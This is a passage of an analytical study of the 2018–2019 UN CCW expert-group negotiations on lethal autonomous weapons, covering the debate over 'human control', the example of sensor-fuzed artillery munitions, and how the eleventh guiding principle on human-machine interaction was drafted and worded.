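The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the March session, develops the legal argument, starting from the premise that IHL imposes duties on combatants and parties to a conflict, not on machines. The law's main rules apply to "attacks", and activating a weapon may be only part of an attack, or not an attack at all. A military command also divides the duties among its members, so that one officer decides whether a precaution is feasible and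 another unit carries it out. The paper concludes that the person operating the weapon need not make every legal judgement, and that the law is already comprehensive.

Supporters of human control started from the same premise, that the law binds people and not machines, but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if only people can comply with IHL, they need enough information and enough influence over the weapon to do so. The United Nations report of the 2018 session records the reply that IHL does not expressly mention human control, but that it can be derived from the requirement to comply with IHL. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), some participants added that a person's judgement must be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid.

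The timing matters because, as Dörmann of the ICRC had told the GGE, nobody can be sure where or when an autonomous weapon will attack. That makes it hard to judge in advance whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, especially if the weapon can roam widely or operate for a long time.

In its March 2019 paper, the United States answered this by describing three uses of autonomy. A missile may home in on a target the operator has already identified, a sensor may give the commander information for a decision, or a weapon may select and engage targets the commander did not know of when activating it. Examples of the third use are a vehicle's protection system that shoots down an incoming rocket and anti-tank mines that troops lay in a mountain pass. The United States argued that even in the third case, a commander can weigh the risk to civilians when activating the weapon, taking account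 of its tested reliability, warnings to civilian aircraft, monitoring, and ammunition that destroys itself if it misses.

The ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". A vehicle shooting down rockets might well be one of those exceptions. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how long in advance, and for how large an area, a commander can make a valid legal judgement, and the text of IHL sets no numerical limit on either.

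The absence of a term from existing law also does not fully support the objection. It is evidence against the claim that human control is already a legal rule, but states write new protocols because the older law lacks something. The CCW also already addresses what a weapon does after its user has left it. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), the United States' own paper for the April session, points out that the protocol on mines recognises the value of mechanisms that disable a mine once it has served its military purpose.

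Both sides cited the Martens clause, an 1899 provision that the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience continue to apply where no specific treaty rule does. In March 2019 Austria welcomed the new chair's attention to the clause, and some delegations argued that certain autonomous weapons would be incompatible with it. The United States cited it as evidence that general principles can be applied to new technology, and recommended that states apply those principles in their own weapons reviews.

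### Weapons already in service

The United States also warned that a focus on control would cast doubt on weapons that many armed forces already use. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems have autonomous functions that help them hit incoming missiles or other projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The HARM missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell detect targets in programmed categories and guide themselves to them. In 2019 some delegations added that many existing weapons allow no real-time supervision. Eklund likewise warns that the concept of human control must not contradict the use of uncontroversial weapons.

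The anti-tank artillery munition in the 2018 report is a good test of this objection. The report does not name the munition or the state that presented it, but it is probably BONUS, a Swedish 155 mm shell that releases two submunitions. *Enhanced distinction* (2019), a post on the ICRC's blog, describes the shell. Surber mentions a Swedish contribution entitled "Sensor-fuzed munition: An autonomous weapon?", and Sweden opened the August debate on the human element with a national presentation, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. ARES's technical survey *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021) includes both BONUS and the SMArt 155.

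The crew chooses only the target area, and nobody can stop the submunitions after release. Each one scans a circle 200 metres across, an area of about 31,000 square metres, or more than four football pitches. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed weapons reviews in two states. The presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead.

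The table applies several standards from the debate to this munition. The second comes from a 2018 briefing by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which defines LAWS as weapons that operate without meaningful human control in identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them.

| Standard | Who proposed it | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person can supervise, intervene and deactivate | ICRC, as an absolute minimum | No, not after release |
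| Meaningful control over identifying, selecting and attacking targets | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | No, if a person must choose each target; perhaps, if choosing the area is enough |
| Limits on duration, range and autonomous functions | Several delegations in 2019 | Yes |
| Human judgement close in time to the attack | A view recorded in 2019 | Probably, since a shell lands soon after firing |
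| Control spread over development and targeting | United Kingdom | Probably |
| Appropriate human judgement over the use of force | United States | Yes, if the crew has good reason to attack that area |
| Not completely outside human control and the chain of command | France, in its later papers | Yes |

The munition fails the standards that require a person to intervene or to choose each target, but passes those that count earlier decisions or limit where and for how long the weapon can search. Writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) find existing definitions either too permissive or too restrictive, and this example illustrates both faults. They consider the crucial issue to be what Estonia and Finland called the "final interaction" between a person and a weapon before it delivers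 force. In this case, the final interaction is firing the shell, and whether that is enough depends on whether choosing an area counts as choosing a target.

The ICRC's position on such a weapon is less clear than its minimum requirements suggest. In its paper, the ICRC notes that civilian safety standards may accept a fail-safe in place of deactivation by a person, and a submunition that destroys itself when it finds no target has a kind of fail-safe. A group of tanks in open country may also be one of the simple environments in which the ICRC thought lawful use possible. The ICRC does not explain how to reconcile this exception for simple environments with its demand that someone always be able to intervene.

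A definition can exclude a weapon before anyone discusses control. One definition in the 2018 chair's summary covers unmanned systems, "other than ammunition", that work without an operator. It would exclude the shell, however little control the crew had. The summary does not name the definition's source, but the definition uses the same term, "fully-autonomous systems", as a Russian proposal that Reaching Critical Will lists.

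The objection succeeds against a rule that requires an abort function or human approval of every target, with no exceptions, but not against one that limits the area, duration and type of target. *Target profiles* (Article 36, 2020) similarly describes sensor-based weapons as applying force within an "envelope" of time and space without human engagement. A rule about the size of that envelope could allow the shell and forbid a weapon that searches for targets over a city for hours. In 2019 delegations considered requiring direct human control with specific exceptions, or meaningful human control combined with specific prohibitions, either of which could have protected existing weapons.

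Long service is also weaker evidence than it seems. A weapon can pass a weapons review and still be unlawful to fire at a particular place. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, argues that their use has gradually made a reduced role for operators seem normal and "appropriate". If so, armed forces' long acceptance of a weapon cannot show that its operators have enough control.

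### Intention in place of control

The American paper of August 2018 calls the focus on human control "misplaced" and argues that what matters is that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The danger is an "unintended engagement", in which a weapon harms people or damages objects that its operators did not mean to hit. One example is an accidental attack on friendly forces. Another is an attack that goes ahead on an authorised target after the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. The directive therefore requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else to stop or seek further human input.

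The paper gives two examples to distinguish judgement from control. An operator may control every part of a weapon but reflexively approve the strikes it recommends, which involves little or no judgement. In the other example, a US Air Force pilot is about to fly into the ground by accident, and an automatic system takes over the controls, averts the collision and hands them back. The pilot briefly loses control but gets the result he or she wanted.

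The first example is a good objection to control in name only, but campaigners had added "meaningful" to exclude that. The ICRC also conceded much of the point. It warned that supervision is not a complete solution, because people trust automated systems too readily, lose track of the situation and feel less responsible when they act through a machine.

The second example does not apply easily to weapons. A pilot almost always wants to avoid the ground, whereas a commander's wish to strike a target depends on who else is there. The crew firing the artillery munition may judge the target area carefully and then learn, after release, that an ambulance has driven into it. They can still exercise judgement but cannot act on it. This is the reverse of the American example, which shows control without judgement, so a rule that mentions only one of the two is incomplete.

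Intention also becomes less specific in the third American scenario, where the commander does not know the target when activating the weapon. An operator who fires at a particular missile launcher intends to hit that launcher, but a commander who deploys a weapon against any tanks that may come through a pass intends to hit tanks in general, and the sensor determines which objects are tanks. The United States considered this general intention sufficient under the rule of distinction if the weapon identified its targets reliably.

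Acheson objected that this relies too heavily on engineering and quoted a programmer's warning that nobody can fully understand software once it is part of a larger body of code. The ICRC distinguished reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well its performance in particular circumstances can be foreseen. An autonomous weapon reacts to its surroundings, so its user cannot fully predict the outcome even if the machine works perfectly. If the weapon uses machine learning, the user may also be unable to predict or explain the process that leads to the outcome.

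The United States had taken this into account in its directive, which requires tests under realistic conditions, including against an adversary's likely countermeasures, and a search for unexpected behaviour. The directive also requires interfaces that operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. These requirements resemble the ICRC's conditions for supervision, but the ICRC wanted states to agree on a minimum, while the United States wanted each state to decide what a particular weapon required.

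### Autonomy and civilian harm

The American paper of April 2018 lists five ways in which autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians. Weapons could disable themselves when no longer needed. Software could find civilians in surveillance video, or estimate the damage from a planned strike. Automated targeting could make weapons more accurate. Robots could replace soldiers who would otherwise have to return fire at once.

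One of the paper's examples is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years without destroying it, then succeeded with a handful of new laser-guided bombs, whose greater accuracy meant that fewer were needed. In March 2019 the United States went further and suggested that using an autonomous weapon more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire might be a precaution that commanders should take under IHL. On this view, a strict requirement of human control, though meant to uphold IHL, could sometimes work against it.

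Most of these examples do not involve a machine choosing its target. People had chosen the bridge, and laser guidance only helped the bombs reach it. Software that finds civilians in a video informs a human decision. The closest example is the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions detect and attack armoured vehicles. The paper compares it favourably with bombs that scatter unguided submunitions but gives no casualty figures for either.

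The experts who addressed the GGE in 2018 did not settle the question. Mary Cummings of Duke University expected autonomous weapons to be far more discriminating than people, whose reactions are slow, but only if engineers solved existing problems with computer perception. Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services warned that otherwise highly accurate deep-learning systems make glaring errors with high confidence. The ICRC added that image recognition systems do not understand context and make mistakes a person never would.

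Some delegations in 2019 considered any weighing of benefits against risks a slippery slope. Several feared that governments would resort to force more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were in danger. Others replied that forces under less threat have less reason to shoot back immediately, which could prevent escalation. Neither side had much evidence because the weapons were not yet in wide use.

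In most of the American examples, precision and human control are compatible. They conflict only where waiting for a person would make a weapon too slow or less accurate. The clearest case is defence against incoming rockets, where the objection to human control is strong. But the targets there are projectiles, so this case gives little support to autonomous attacks on people or vehicles in places where civilians may be present.

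### Did the objections protect weapons programmes?

Campaigners suspected that some states were arguing over wording to cause delay. In August 2018 Acheson wrote that states which want "flexibility" to develop weapons that kill without a human operator prefer slow discussions, and may therefore claim that nobody agrees on what human control means. Acheson also linked Australia's growing optimism about autonomous weapons to its investment in the arms industry and its aim of becoming one of the world's ten largest arms exporters. ICT4Peace also thought that objecting to "human control" could be a tactic to delay an outcome document.

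The objectors' own papers support part of this. The United States defended specific weapons in its arsenal, expected autonomous functions to become appropriate in more situations as engineers improved them, and urged states to encourage the technology instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. It plainly wanted to remain free to develop such weapons. Its complaint about vagueness also suggests this, because it did not apply the same test to "appropriate". So does its opposition to codifying standards, which further discussion of definitions would not have overcome.

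There is less evidence that the arguments were a pretext. The United States had adopted its standard of human judgement in a 2012 directive, before the CCW took up the subject, so it did not invent the standard to obstruct the GGE. But the directive was itself a policy for developing and using autonomous weapons, so the early date fits a wish to protect weapons programmes as well as a sincere legal view. Acheson introduced the link to Australian industry with "perhaps" and cited no Australian official or document that made the link. In its statement on the mandate for 2019, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Australia did openly ask for a discussion of the technology's benefits as well as its challenges.

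Whether a state had a weapons programme also did not fully determine its position. Britain, a major military power, accepted the term "human control". China told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them, so a state could support a prohibition without giving up the technology. Eklund did not argue against all regulation but found the concept of human control too poorly defined to base regulation on.

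## How the eleventh principle was drafted in 2019

In 2019 the GGE added a principle on human-machine interaction to the ten it had agreed the year before. It adopted the new principle with the rest of its report at 03:08 on Thursday 22 August. On Tuesday 20 August, delegates had been working on a draft that made "human control" a subject for the group's next two years of talks, but the adopted report does not contain the phrase.

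Most detailed accounts of this negotiation come from people campaigning for a treaty. Acheson wrote daily reports for Reaching Critical Will, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, issued his own summary as a United Nations document in November 2019, but it attributes opinions only to "some", "several" or "many" delegations, without naming states. *Recent Trends in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Yoshida, 2020) is a law professor's account of the August session. Yoshida attended the session but relies on Acheson's reports for the dispute over human control.

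The campaigners' accounts of what the drafts contained are probably reliable, because they were addressing delegates who had the same drafts. The list of states that objected to "human control" is less certain, because Acheson is the only source for it.

### Seven days and a new chair

Because Russia insisted on seven days of formal meetings instead of ten, the GGE had five days in March and two in August, when it had to agree on a report. The European Union (2019) called this insufficient in its statement to the August session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

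Gjorgjinski was a minister counsellor standing in for his country's ambassador. Delegations had told him early in the year that they wanted discussions aimed at an outcome, so he left out the usual general debate. He added an agenda item on the challenges that autonomous weapons might pose to IHL and wrote questions for delegations. One was whether autonomy belongs to a weapon as a whole or to particular functions, such as navigation or target selection. Another was whether it is useful to distinguish weapons aimed at objects from weapons aimed at people.

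This plan met resistance on the first morning, 25 March. Digital Watch records a proposal to delete the questions, because they would take time from the substance, and to shorten the discussion of the human element. The second change would have left less time for the debate most relevant to human control. The questions were kept. Several delegations answered them, and the group's report reproduces them in an annex.

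The week's only concrete result was reportedly a change of title, from "Possible Guiding Principles" to "Guiding Principles". By August the European Union was calling them "the 10 guiding principles" and encouraging states to take them into account in national policy. The group had left itself two days to agree on anything further.

### The drafts of May, June and August

Two days are too few to write a report from scratch, so Gjorgjinski circulated drafts and held informal consultations on them. These took place on 15 May, 28 June, 15 August and 19 August. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin count only three days, perhaps leaving out 19 August because it was the eve of the formal session. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) counted more than 50 states at the 28 June consultation.

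*This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (Acheson, 2019) reports that Russia took part in none of the consultations. Russia lost little by staying away, because informal meetings could not adopt anything. Under the consensus rule, it could still reopen any passage in August, even one that everyone else had spent three months settling.

The table follows the dates in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, except that it corrects the date of the first draft. The list gives 19 May, four days after the meeting that discussed the draft. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to CCW informal consultation, 15 May* (2019) comments on a chair's non-paper dated 7 May, and Gjorgjinski's summary also places the non-paper before the May meeting. The 19 May date is either an error or the date of a revised version.

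| Draft | Where delegations discussed it | "Human control" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May (listed as 19 May) | Consultation of 15 May | No clear evidence |
| 19 June | Consultation of 28 June | No clear evidence |
| 9 August | Consultations of 15 August and probably 19 August | Absent by 19 August |
| 19 August, evening | Formal session, 20 August | In paragraph 24(d) of the recommendations |
| 21 August (two texts) | Formal session, 21 August | Accounts differ |
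| 22 August (two texts) | Adopted at 03:08 | Phrase absent, though "control" remains in paragraph 22(b) |

In the May non-paper, Gjorgjinski arranged his draft conclusions as sub-points under the existing principles. Any conclusion about human control would therefore have had to go under a principle on another subject, most naturally (b), on human responsibility. In June he proposed making some of the points new principles instead. His summary does not list them, but human-machine interaction was presumably among them, since it is the only subject the group later added.

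The June draft was six pages long and ended with four paragraphs of recommendations. It proposed working groups, an exchange of best practices and steps to "operationalize" the principles. Paragraph 14 gave the group two more years to "work towards developing a framework". The Campaign asked what working groups would do without a clear goal, and why states should exchange best practices for weapons that, according to the CCW, did not yet exist.

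The Campaign, however, refused to comment on the conclusions. It considered further principles "completely insufficient" and feared that governments would use them to justify investing in autonomous weapons. Its refusal was consistent with its demand for a treaty, but it meant that the largest coalition in favour of human control offered no wording in June for the passage that principle (c) would come from. ICRAC, the academics' committee on robot arms control, was similarly unenthusiastic in August, and reminded the chair that the principles were meant to guide the discussions, not to be their outcome.

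In Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delivered on the Campaign's behalf on 15 August, Wareham complained that "human control" was "gradually being written out of the CCW lexicon". Four weaker expressions were replacing it: human judgement, human element, human-machine interaction and human responsibility. Wareham argued that control was the stronger concept because it covers both a person's judgement and their actions.

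Of those four expressions, "human responsibility" was already in principle (b), and "human-machine interaction" was already in the title of the GGE's agenda item on the human element. The complaint was therefore more about which established terms the chair was choosing for text that everyone had to accept than about new vocabulary.

The wording for the possible outcome also changed. The June draft had referred to a "normative instrument", which the Campaign took to mean something without legal force. The August draft changed this to "normative framework", and the 19 August version changed it again to "normative and operational frameworks". Acheson explains that the ambiguity was deliberate. States that wanted a treaty could read the phrase as a treaty, while others could read it as political guidelines or something weaker. The United States was convinced that it could only mean a treaty,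 and objected.

### The reference in paragraph 24(d)

On Monday 19 August, at the last informal consultation, ICRAC (2019) protested that the draft did not mention "human control", let alone "meaningful human control". Gjorgjinski issued a new version that evening. Acheson reports that it provided for thirty days of meetings in 2020 and 2021, at which the group would work on "reaching common understandings of human control" and examine legal, technological and military questions. Yoshida, who kept a copy of the draft, also lists human control among the subjects proposed for those two years.

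The next day, in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019), Wareham welcomed "the new reference to human control in paragraph 24(d)" of the recommendations. The word "new" matches ICRAC's protest of the day before. Wareham's editorial in that morning's conference newsletter, *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots* (2019), still included a complaint that the phrase was disappearing. The passage repeats the 15 August statement almost word for word, so Wareham probably wrote it before the new draft came out.

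A reference in the recommendations would have put human control on the agenda for 2020 and 2021, but it would not have required any state to exercise such control. It would have committed the whole group, including the objectors, to looking for a shared meaning of the term. The lack of a shared meaning was one of the objectors' main reasons for rejecting it.

The European Union's statement that Tuesday fits the new draft closely. It called for "common understandings on elements of human control" in future work, and separately for additional principles, "particularly on human-machine interaction". Some other delegations wanted human control in the principle itself, but the Union, one of the larger groups sympathetic to the idea, did not insist on it.

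### Tuesday's debate

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Russia as the first country to speak on the draft conclusions on 20 August. Russia had missed every consultation and brought a long list of amendments. Acheson reports that it wanted to delete the references to human control, ethics and morality, and to discuss specific weapon systems where the text referred to "emerging technologies". It also objected to any mention of international law other than IHL.

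The last of these demands bears on principle (c), which ends with a reference to "applicable international law". Russia called the phrase excessive, arguing that the CCW deals with IHL. Yoshida, citing the campaigners' record of the debate, lists ten states that defended it: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg, Mexico, the Netherlands, South Korea and Venezuela. They argued that the phrase kept the report consistent with documents the group had already agreed, and that other law, such as human rights law, also applies to these weapons. India warned that deleting the phrase would make consensus difficult, and it stayed in.

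Australia and South Korea were on that list even though both opposed new law on autonomous weapons. Defending words they had already accepted did not commit them to anything new. India's warning also shows that the consensus rule can work against a state that wants to remove text, because other states can refuse to accept a report without it.

On the same day, the United States made an easier request: to add the word "requirements" wherever the draft mentioned IHL, so that the text would cover the law's detailed rules as well as its general principles. Australia and Japan welcomed the idea, the Netherlands supported it, and the ICRC called it useful. Yoshida infers from this that the GGE regarded existing law as sufficient for autonomous weapons. That inference goes too far, since a delegation could want IHL described accurately and still want a treaty to add to it.

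More than a dozen states stressed the importance of human control during the day, by Wareham's count. Chile and Austria argued that machines cannot replace human judgement. Acheson names Australia, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not France, as states that were trying to weaken the draft.

### The last session

The secretariat and the chair needed most of Wednesday to work Tuesday's comments into a revised text, and the afternoon meeting did not begin until four o'clock. Gjorgjinski thought delegations had already discussed the draft enough. According to Yoshida, he planned a brief check and hoped to adopt the report by early evening. Instead, delegations went through the draft word by word for eleven hours.

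At one stage Russia proposed changes to every paragraph of the conclusions and recommendations. Acheson reports in *While a few countries control the CCW* (2019) that the organisers projected the document on a screen and tracked the amendments as they came in. Russia also disputed that autonomy was a central characteristic of autonomous weapons.

Acheson writes that the United States objected to "any and all references" to human control, and that France, Russia and the United Kingdom were the most vocal of the other objectors. They particularly did not want the term in the new principle. They accepted "consideration of the human element", and the report has a paragraph under that heading. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore "human control" but failed.

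The inclusion of France and Britain is surprising, because both governments had used the term. Both also belonged to the European Union, whose common statements on foreign policy need every member's agreement. On Tuesday the Union had called for a common understanding of the "extent and type of human control" that the law requires. Kayser and Beck also found that European states appeared to agree that human control was the central element of the debate.

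The phrase "any and all references" is therefore probably too broad for these two states. Acheson's narrower point, that they did not want the term in the principle, is easier to believe. A government can discuss what human control means and still refuse to endorse it as a standard until its meaning is settled. Yoshida names the same four objectors but cites Acheson for them, so this is not independent confirmation. Gjorgjinski's summary confirms only that "some delegations" still questioned whether focusing on the term was useful, given how differently people interpreted it.

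In the early hours of Thursday, the United States insisted that it was open to discussing human control in the future. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Germany and others replied that they expected human control to be a key subject in 2020. Both sides could claim a gain from the exchange, but the American offer was not binding and did not appear in the recommendations.

Yoshida instead writes that the United States offered to leave room for future discussion early in Wednesday's proceedings and later insisted on deleting the term, which would mean that it hardened its position during the day. But Yoshida's source is again Acheson's article, which places the offer in "the early hours of Thursday", so Yoshida probably misread "early". If Acheson's order is right, the offer was a concession to states that had already lost the argument over the text.

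### When the term was removed

Acheson also writes that "human control" was "removed early from the draft text" and never reinserted. This seems to contradict Wareham, who had welcomed a new reference to human control on Tuesday.

The two accounts agree if "early" means early in the formal session. Acheson is discussing "this round of negotiations over the final report", and the draft lost its lists of possible topics for the legal, technological and military work at about that time, on Tuesday night. If the reference in paragraph 24(d) was removed with them, it lasted little more than a day, and its supporters spent the final session trying to restore it.

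The May or June draft may instead have included the term in its conclusions. Gjorgjinski would then have removed it before August and restored it on 19 August only in the recommendations, so "never reinserted" would be true only of the conclusions. The Campaign's remark that the phrase was "gradually" disappearing gives this explanation some support, although Wareham was describing the vocabulary of the talks generally. The first explanation is simpler because it does not depend on what the May and June drafts contained.

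On either reading, the term was absent on the afternoon of 19 August, was in the recommendations on 20 August, and was absent again from the text adopted on 22 August.

Acheson attributes the removal partly to bias in favour of military powers and Western states, citing the treatment of weapons reviews as evidence. Weapons reviews also came under attack in August, but Gjorgjinski defended them by saying that they had a lot of support and that the group had discussed them at length. Acheson argues that this was at least as true of human control, since the great majority of states supported some version of it.

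But weapons reviews, unlike human control, were also already in one of the ten principles agreed in 2018. A chair looking for wording that nobody could easily reject would have found it for the reviews but not for human control.

What happened to Russia's other amendments supports this explanation. The references to ethics, applicable international law and emerging technologies all stayed in the text, and all three had appeared in earlier agreed texts. Of the expressions Russia reportedly wanted to delete, "human control" had the weakest basis in such texts. It was also the one that three other permanent members of the Security Council opposed, if Acheson's list is right. These facts do not rule out bias, but they make it a less complete explanation.

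The supporters of the term "human control" could have refused to adopt a report without it, as India had hinted that some would do over international law, but none did. By refusing, they would have lost the eleventh principle and the recommendation for further talks, with no guarantee that the report would then include the term.

### The text of principle (c)

The British NGO Article 36 (2019) reproduces the new principle's two sentences in its commentary. Under the first, people may interact with a weapon in different ways and at different points in its life cycle, but this interaction "should ensure" that any potential use of the weapon complies with "applicable international law", above all IHL. Under the second, whoever determines the "quality and extent" of the interaction should weigh several factors, among them the "operational context" and what the weapons system as a whole is like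 and can do.

Very little of the eleventh principle was new in 2019. Its reference to the stages of a weapon's life cycle goes back to Gill's "sunrise slide" of 2018. Its second sentence takes the words "extent and quality" from the 2018 report and reverses their order. That sentence lists factors to weigh but sets no minimum level of human-machine interaction.

The new principle's main addition is a link between human-machine interaction and IHL, which the group had treated separately in 2018. It makes compliance with IHL the purpose of the interaction. This keeps the structure of the supporters' legal argument for human control but replaces the disputed word "control" with "interaction".

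The same sentence appears twice in the report, as paragraph 16(a) of the conclusions and as a principle in the annex. This fits Gjorgjinski's method since May of drafting conclusions alongside the principles and then turning some of those conclusions into principles. The group placed the new text directly after principle (b), on human responsibility.

Yoshida mistakenly identifies the new principle as (k), on the CCW as an appropriate framework, but that text was already in the 2018 list as (j). Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* confirms that the addition concerned human-machine interaction.

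The European Union had asked for a principle on this subject and got one. The ICRC welcomed the principle as a complement to the other ten, but repeated that its main concern was the loss of human control over the use of force. Acheson thought the report had left out "the most important concept for these discussions".

### The passage on algorithmic bias

Another deletion attracted less attention. Earlier drafts included a warning that bias in the data used to program weapons "may diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". The adopted report mentions possible bias in data sets but does not describe these effects.

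Campaigners cared about the passage because an autonomous weapon would recognise people by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored profile of a target. Acheson reports that two NGOs, Mines Action Canada and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argued that bias in such profiles could expose people to attack because of their sex, race or ethnicity. The European Union had also asked the group to take gender into account.

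Ireland and South Africa asked during the session why the words had been removed. According to Acheson, nobody had objected to them, and the two delegations received no real answer. Acheson contrasts this with the care taken over Russia's amendments.

The deleted words reappear almost unchanged in the November summary by the chair, Gjorgjinski, with an added reference to the possible consequences for compliance with IHL. He introduces them neutrally, writing that "questions were raised" about data bias, so he did not reject the idea himself. He also explains that this part of the summary covers subjects on which the group could not reach consensus, which is hard to reconcile with Acheson's report that nobody had objected. The public record does not show whether a delegation objected in private or Gjorgjinski cut the sentence to shorten a text that was already in difficulty.

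Either way, the passage moved from a text that every state had to accept to a summary that was the chair's responsibility alone. "Human control" also moved to the summary, where Gjorgjinski wrote that many delegations considered "meaningful human control" necessary for compliance with IHL and other applicable law.

### "Control" in the adopted report

The GGE's report, which the United Nations published on 25 September 2019, does not contain the phrase "human control", but it still uses the word "control". According to Yoshida's paragraph-by-paragraph account, the word appears in paragraph 22(b), where the group agreed that the type and degree of human-machine interaction needed further clarification, "including elements of control and judgement". "Loss of control" of a system also appears in paragraph 23(a), in a list of risks that states should consider when they design, test and use these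 weapons. The phrase "command and control" remained in what was now principle (d).

Paragraph 17(e) describes human judgement as essential to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Gjorgjinski divided the conclusions into two groups. He wrote that paragraphs 17, 19, 21 and 23 "enjoyed consensus on ideas and concepts as worded", whereas paragraphs 18, 20, 22 and 24 indicated points that needed more work. By that classification, the states had agreed that human judgement is essential, but had agreed only to clarify what part control should play.

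This was close to the American position, though the report did not adopt the full American formula. Supporters of human control could still raise the subject again, citing paragraph 22(b), the chair's summary and the offer the United States had made in the early hours of the morning.

The recommendations were less detailed than the draft of 19 August. The group would spend 2020 and 2021 on legal, technological and military aspects, "bearing in mind ethical considerations", but the earlier lists of topics and the search for a common understanding of human control were gone. Its four policy options from 2018 remained under consideration, with no agreement on any of them. Separate meeting days for each aspect replaced the working groups proposed in June, because delegations could not agree on the details.

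The group recommended that the annual meeting endorse all eleven principles. It left the meeting to choose between twenty, twenty-five and thirty days of further talks, and to decide whether those talks should include the "development" of a framework.

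## What "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction" require

Principles (b), (c) and (d) require people to answer for the use of autonomous weapons, but do not require anyone to control a particular attack. An officer who releases a weapon over a district for three days can satisfy (b) and (d) as fully as one who releases it over a field for ten minutes. Principle (c) can distinguish between these cases only by reference to IHL, and the parties disagreed about what IHL requires.

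### Principle (b): responsibility for decisions

The main clause of principle (b) is "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The principles use no stronger word than "must". "Retained" implies that people already have this responsibility. The clause does not specify who must retain it. States are the obvious candidates, since they adopted the text, but the responsible human could be a commander, an operator or an official who approved the weapon.

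The principle covers human responsibility for decisions on the use of a weapon, which is narrower than it sounds. An officer who orders a launch makes such a decision, but when the weapon then picks one vehicle out of several, arguably nobody makes a further decision about using it. Elsewhere in its 2018 report, the group wrote that humans must remain accountable for "decisions on the use of force", a phrase that covers each strike more naturally. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International Law, quotes the principle as referring to "lethal force", but the adopted text refers to weapons systems. The essay's wording would make it easier to argue that a person must be responsible for every choice of target.

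The next sentence of (b) extends human responsibility to the weapon's entire life cycle, but only as something that "should be considered". A state could therefore comply by considering how responsibility applies during design, even if it changed nothing. The reference to the life cycle could bring in software designers and procurement officials whom investigators might otherwise overlook. It could also spread responsibility over so many people that each has little.

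Principle (b) gives a reason for this: "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It uses both "responsibility" and "accountability" without defining either. Accountability means having to answer for one's actions, by explaining them and, if necessary, facing discipline or trial. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin quote Brazil's definition from the 2019 talks, "legal answerability over one's actions and choices". Responsibility is broader. It can mean a duty that comes with a post, such as an officer's responsibility for an artillery battery, or a connection between a person's choices and an outcome that makes it fair to blame the person.

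The two usually go together, but not when an officer has to answer for something he or she could neither foresee nor prevent. The reason given in (b) does not address that situation. If a machine cannot answer for an attack, some person must, but that person may have had no influence on the attack beyond starting it.

### Principle (c): interaction that secures compliance

Under (c), human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the potential use of these weapons complies with international law. "Should" is weaker than the "must" of (b) and (d), although "ensure" partly makes up for this because it refers to a result, not just an effort. But that result is compliance with rules that already bind states, so whether (c) requires that a person be able to stop the weapon depends on whether IHL does. The word "potential" also fits a state's assessment of a weapon before its use, such as a weapons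 review.

Human-machine interaction "may take various forms" and may happen at "various stages". Writing the targeting software, entering coordinates, watching a screen and pressing an abort button are all forms of interaction. A state may choose among these, and the wording does not prevent it from relying mainly on the earliest stages.

The ICRC used "human-machine interaction" more narrowly than the GGE. Its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* lists human-machine interaction, meaning supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate, as one kind of control over autonomous weapons, alongside limits on the weapon and on where armed forces use it. In the GGE's 2019 report, interaction is the overarching concept, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin put it, and "elements of control and judgement" come under it.

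The second sentence of (c) concerns the "quality and extent" of the interaction. This is a real concession to supporters of human control, because it implies that a person can be involved too little or in the wrong way. But the sentence does not specify who determines the right amount. It names only two factors, the operational context and the features of the weapons system "as a whole", though the word "including" leaves room for others. Size of area, length of operation, type of target, presence of civilians and the chance to intervene could all count as operational context or as characteristics of the weapon, but a state does not have to examine any of them separately. "As a whole" may also draw attention away from the critical functions, which mattered most to supporters of control.

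Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by the NGO's managing partner Richard Moyes, reads this sentence as implying that, if the operational context matters, at least some of the interaction should take place when somebody can take that context into account. On this reading, design and testing alone would not be enough. But Moyes also points out that "operational context" has no fixed breadth. It could mean the circumstances of one operation, or just that the system will be used at sea.

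### Principle (d): command and control as a hierarchy

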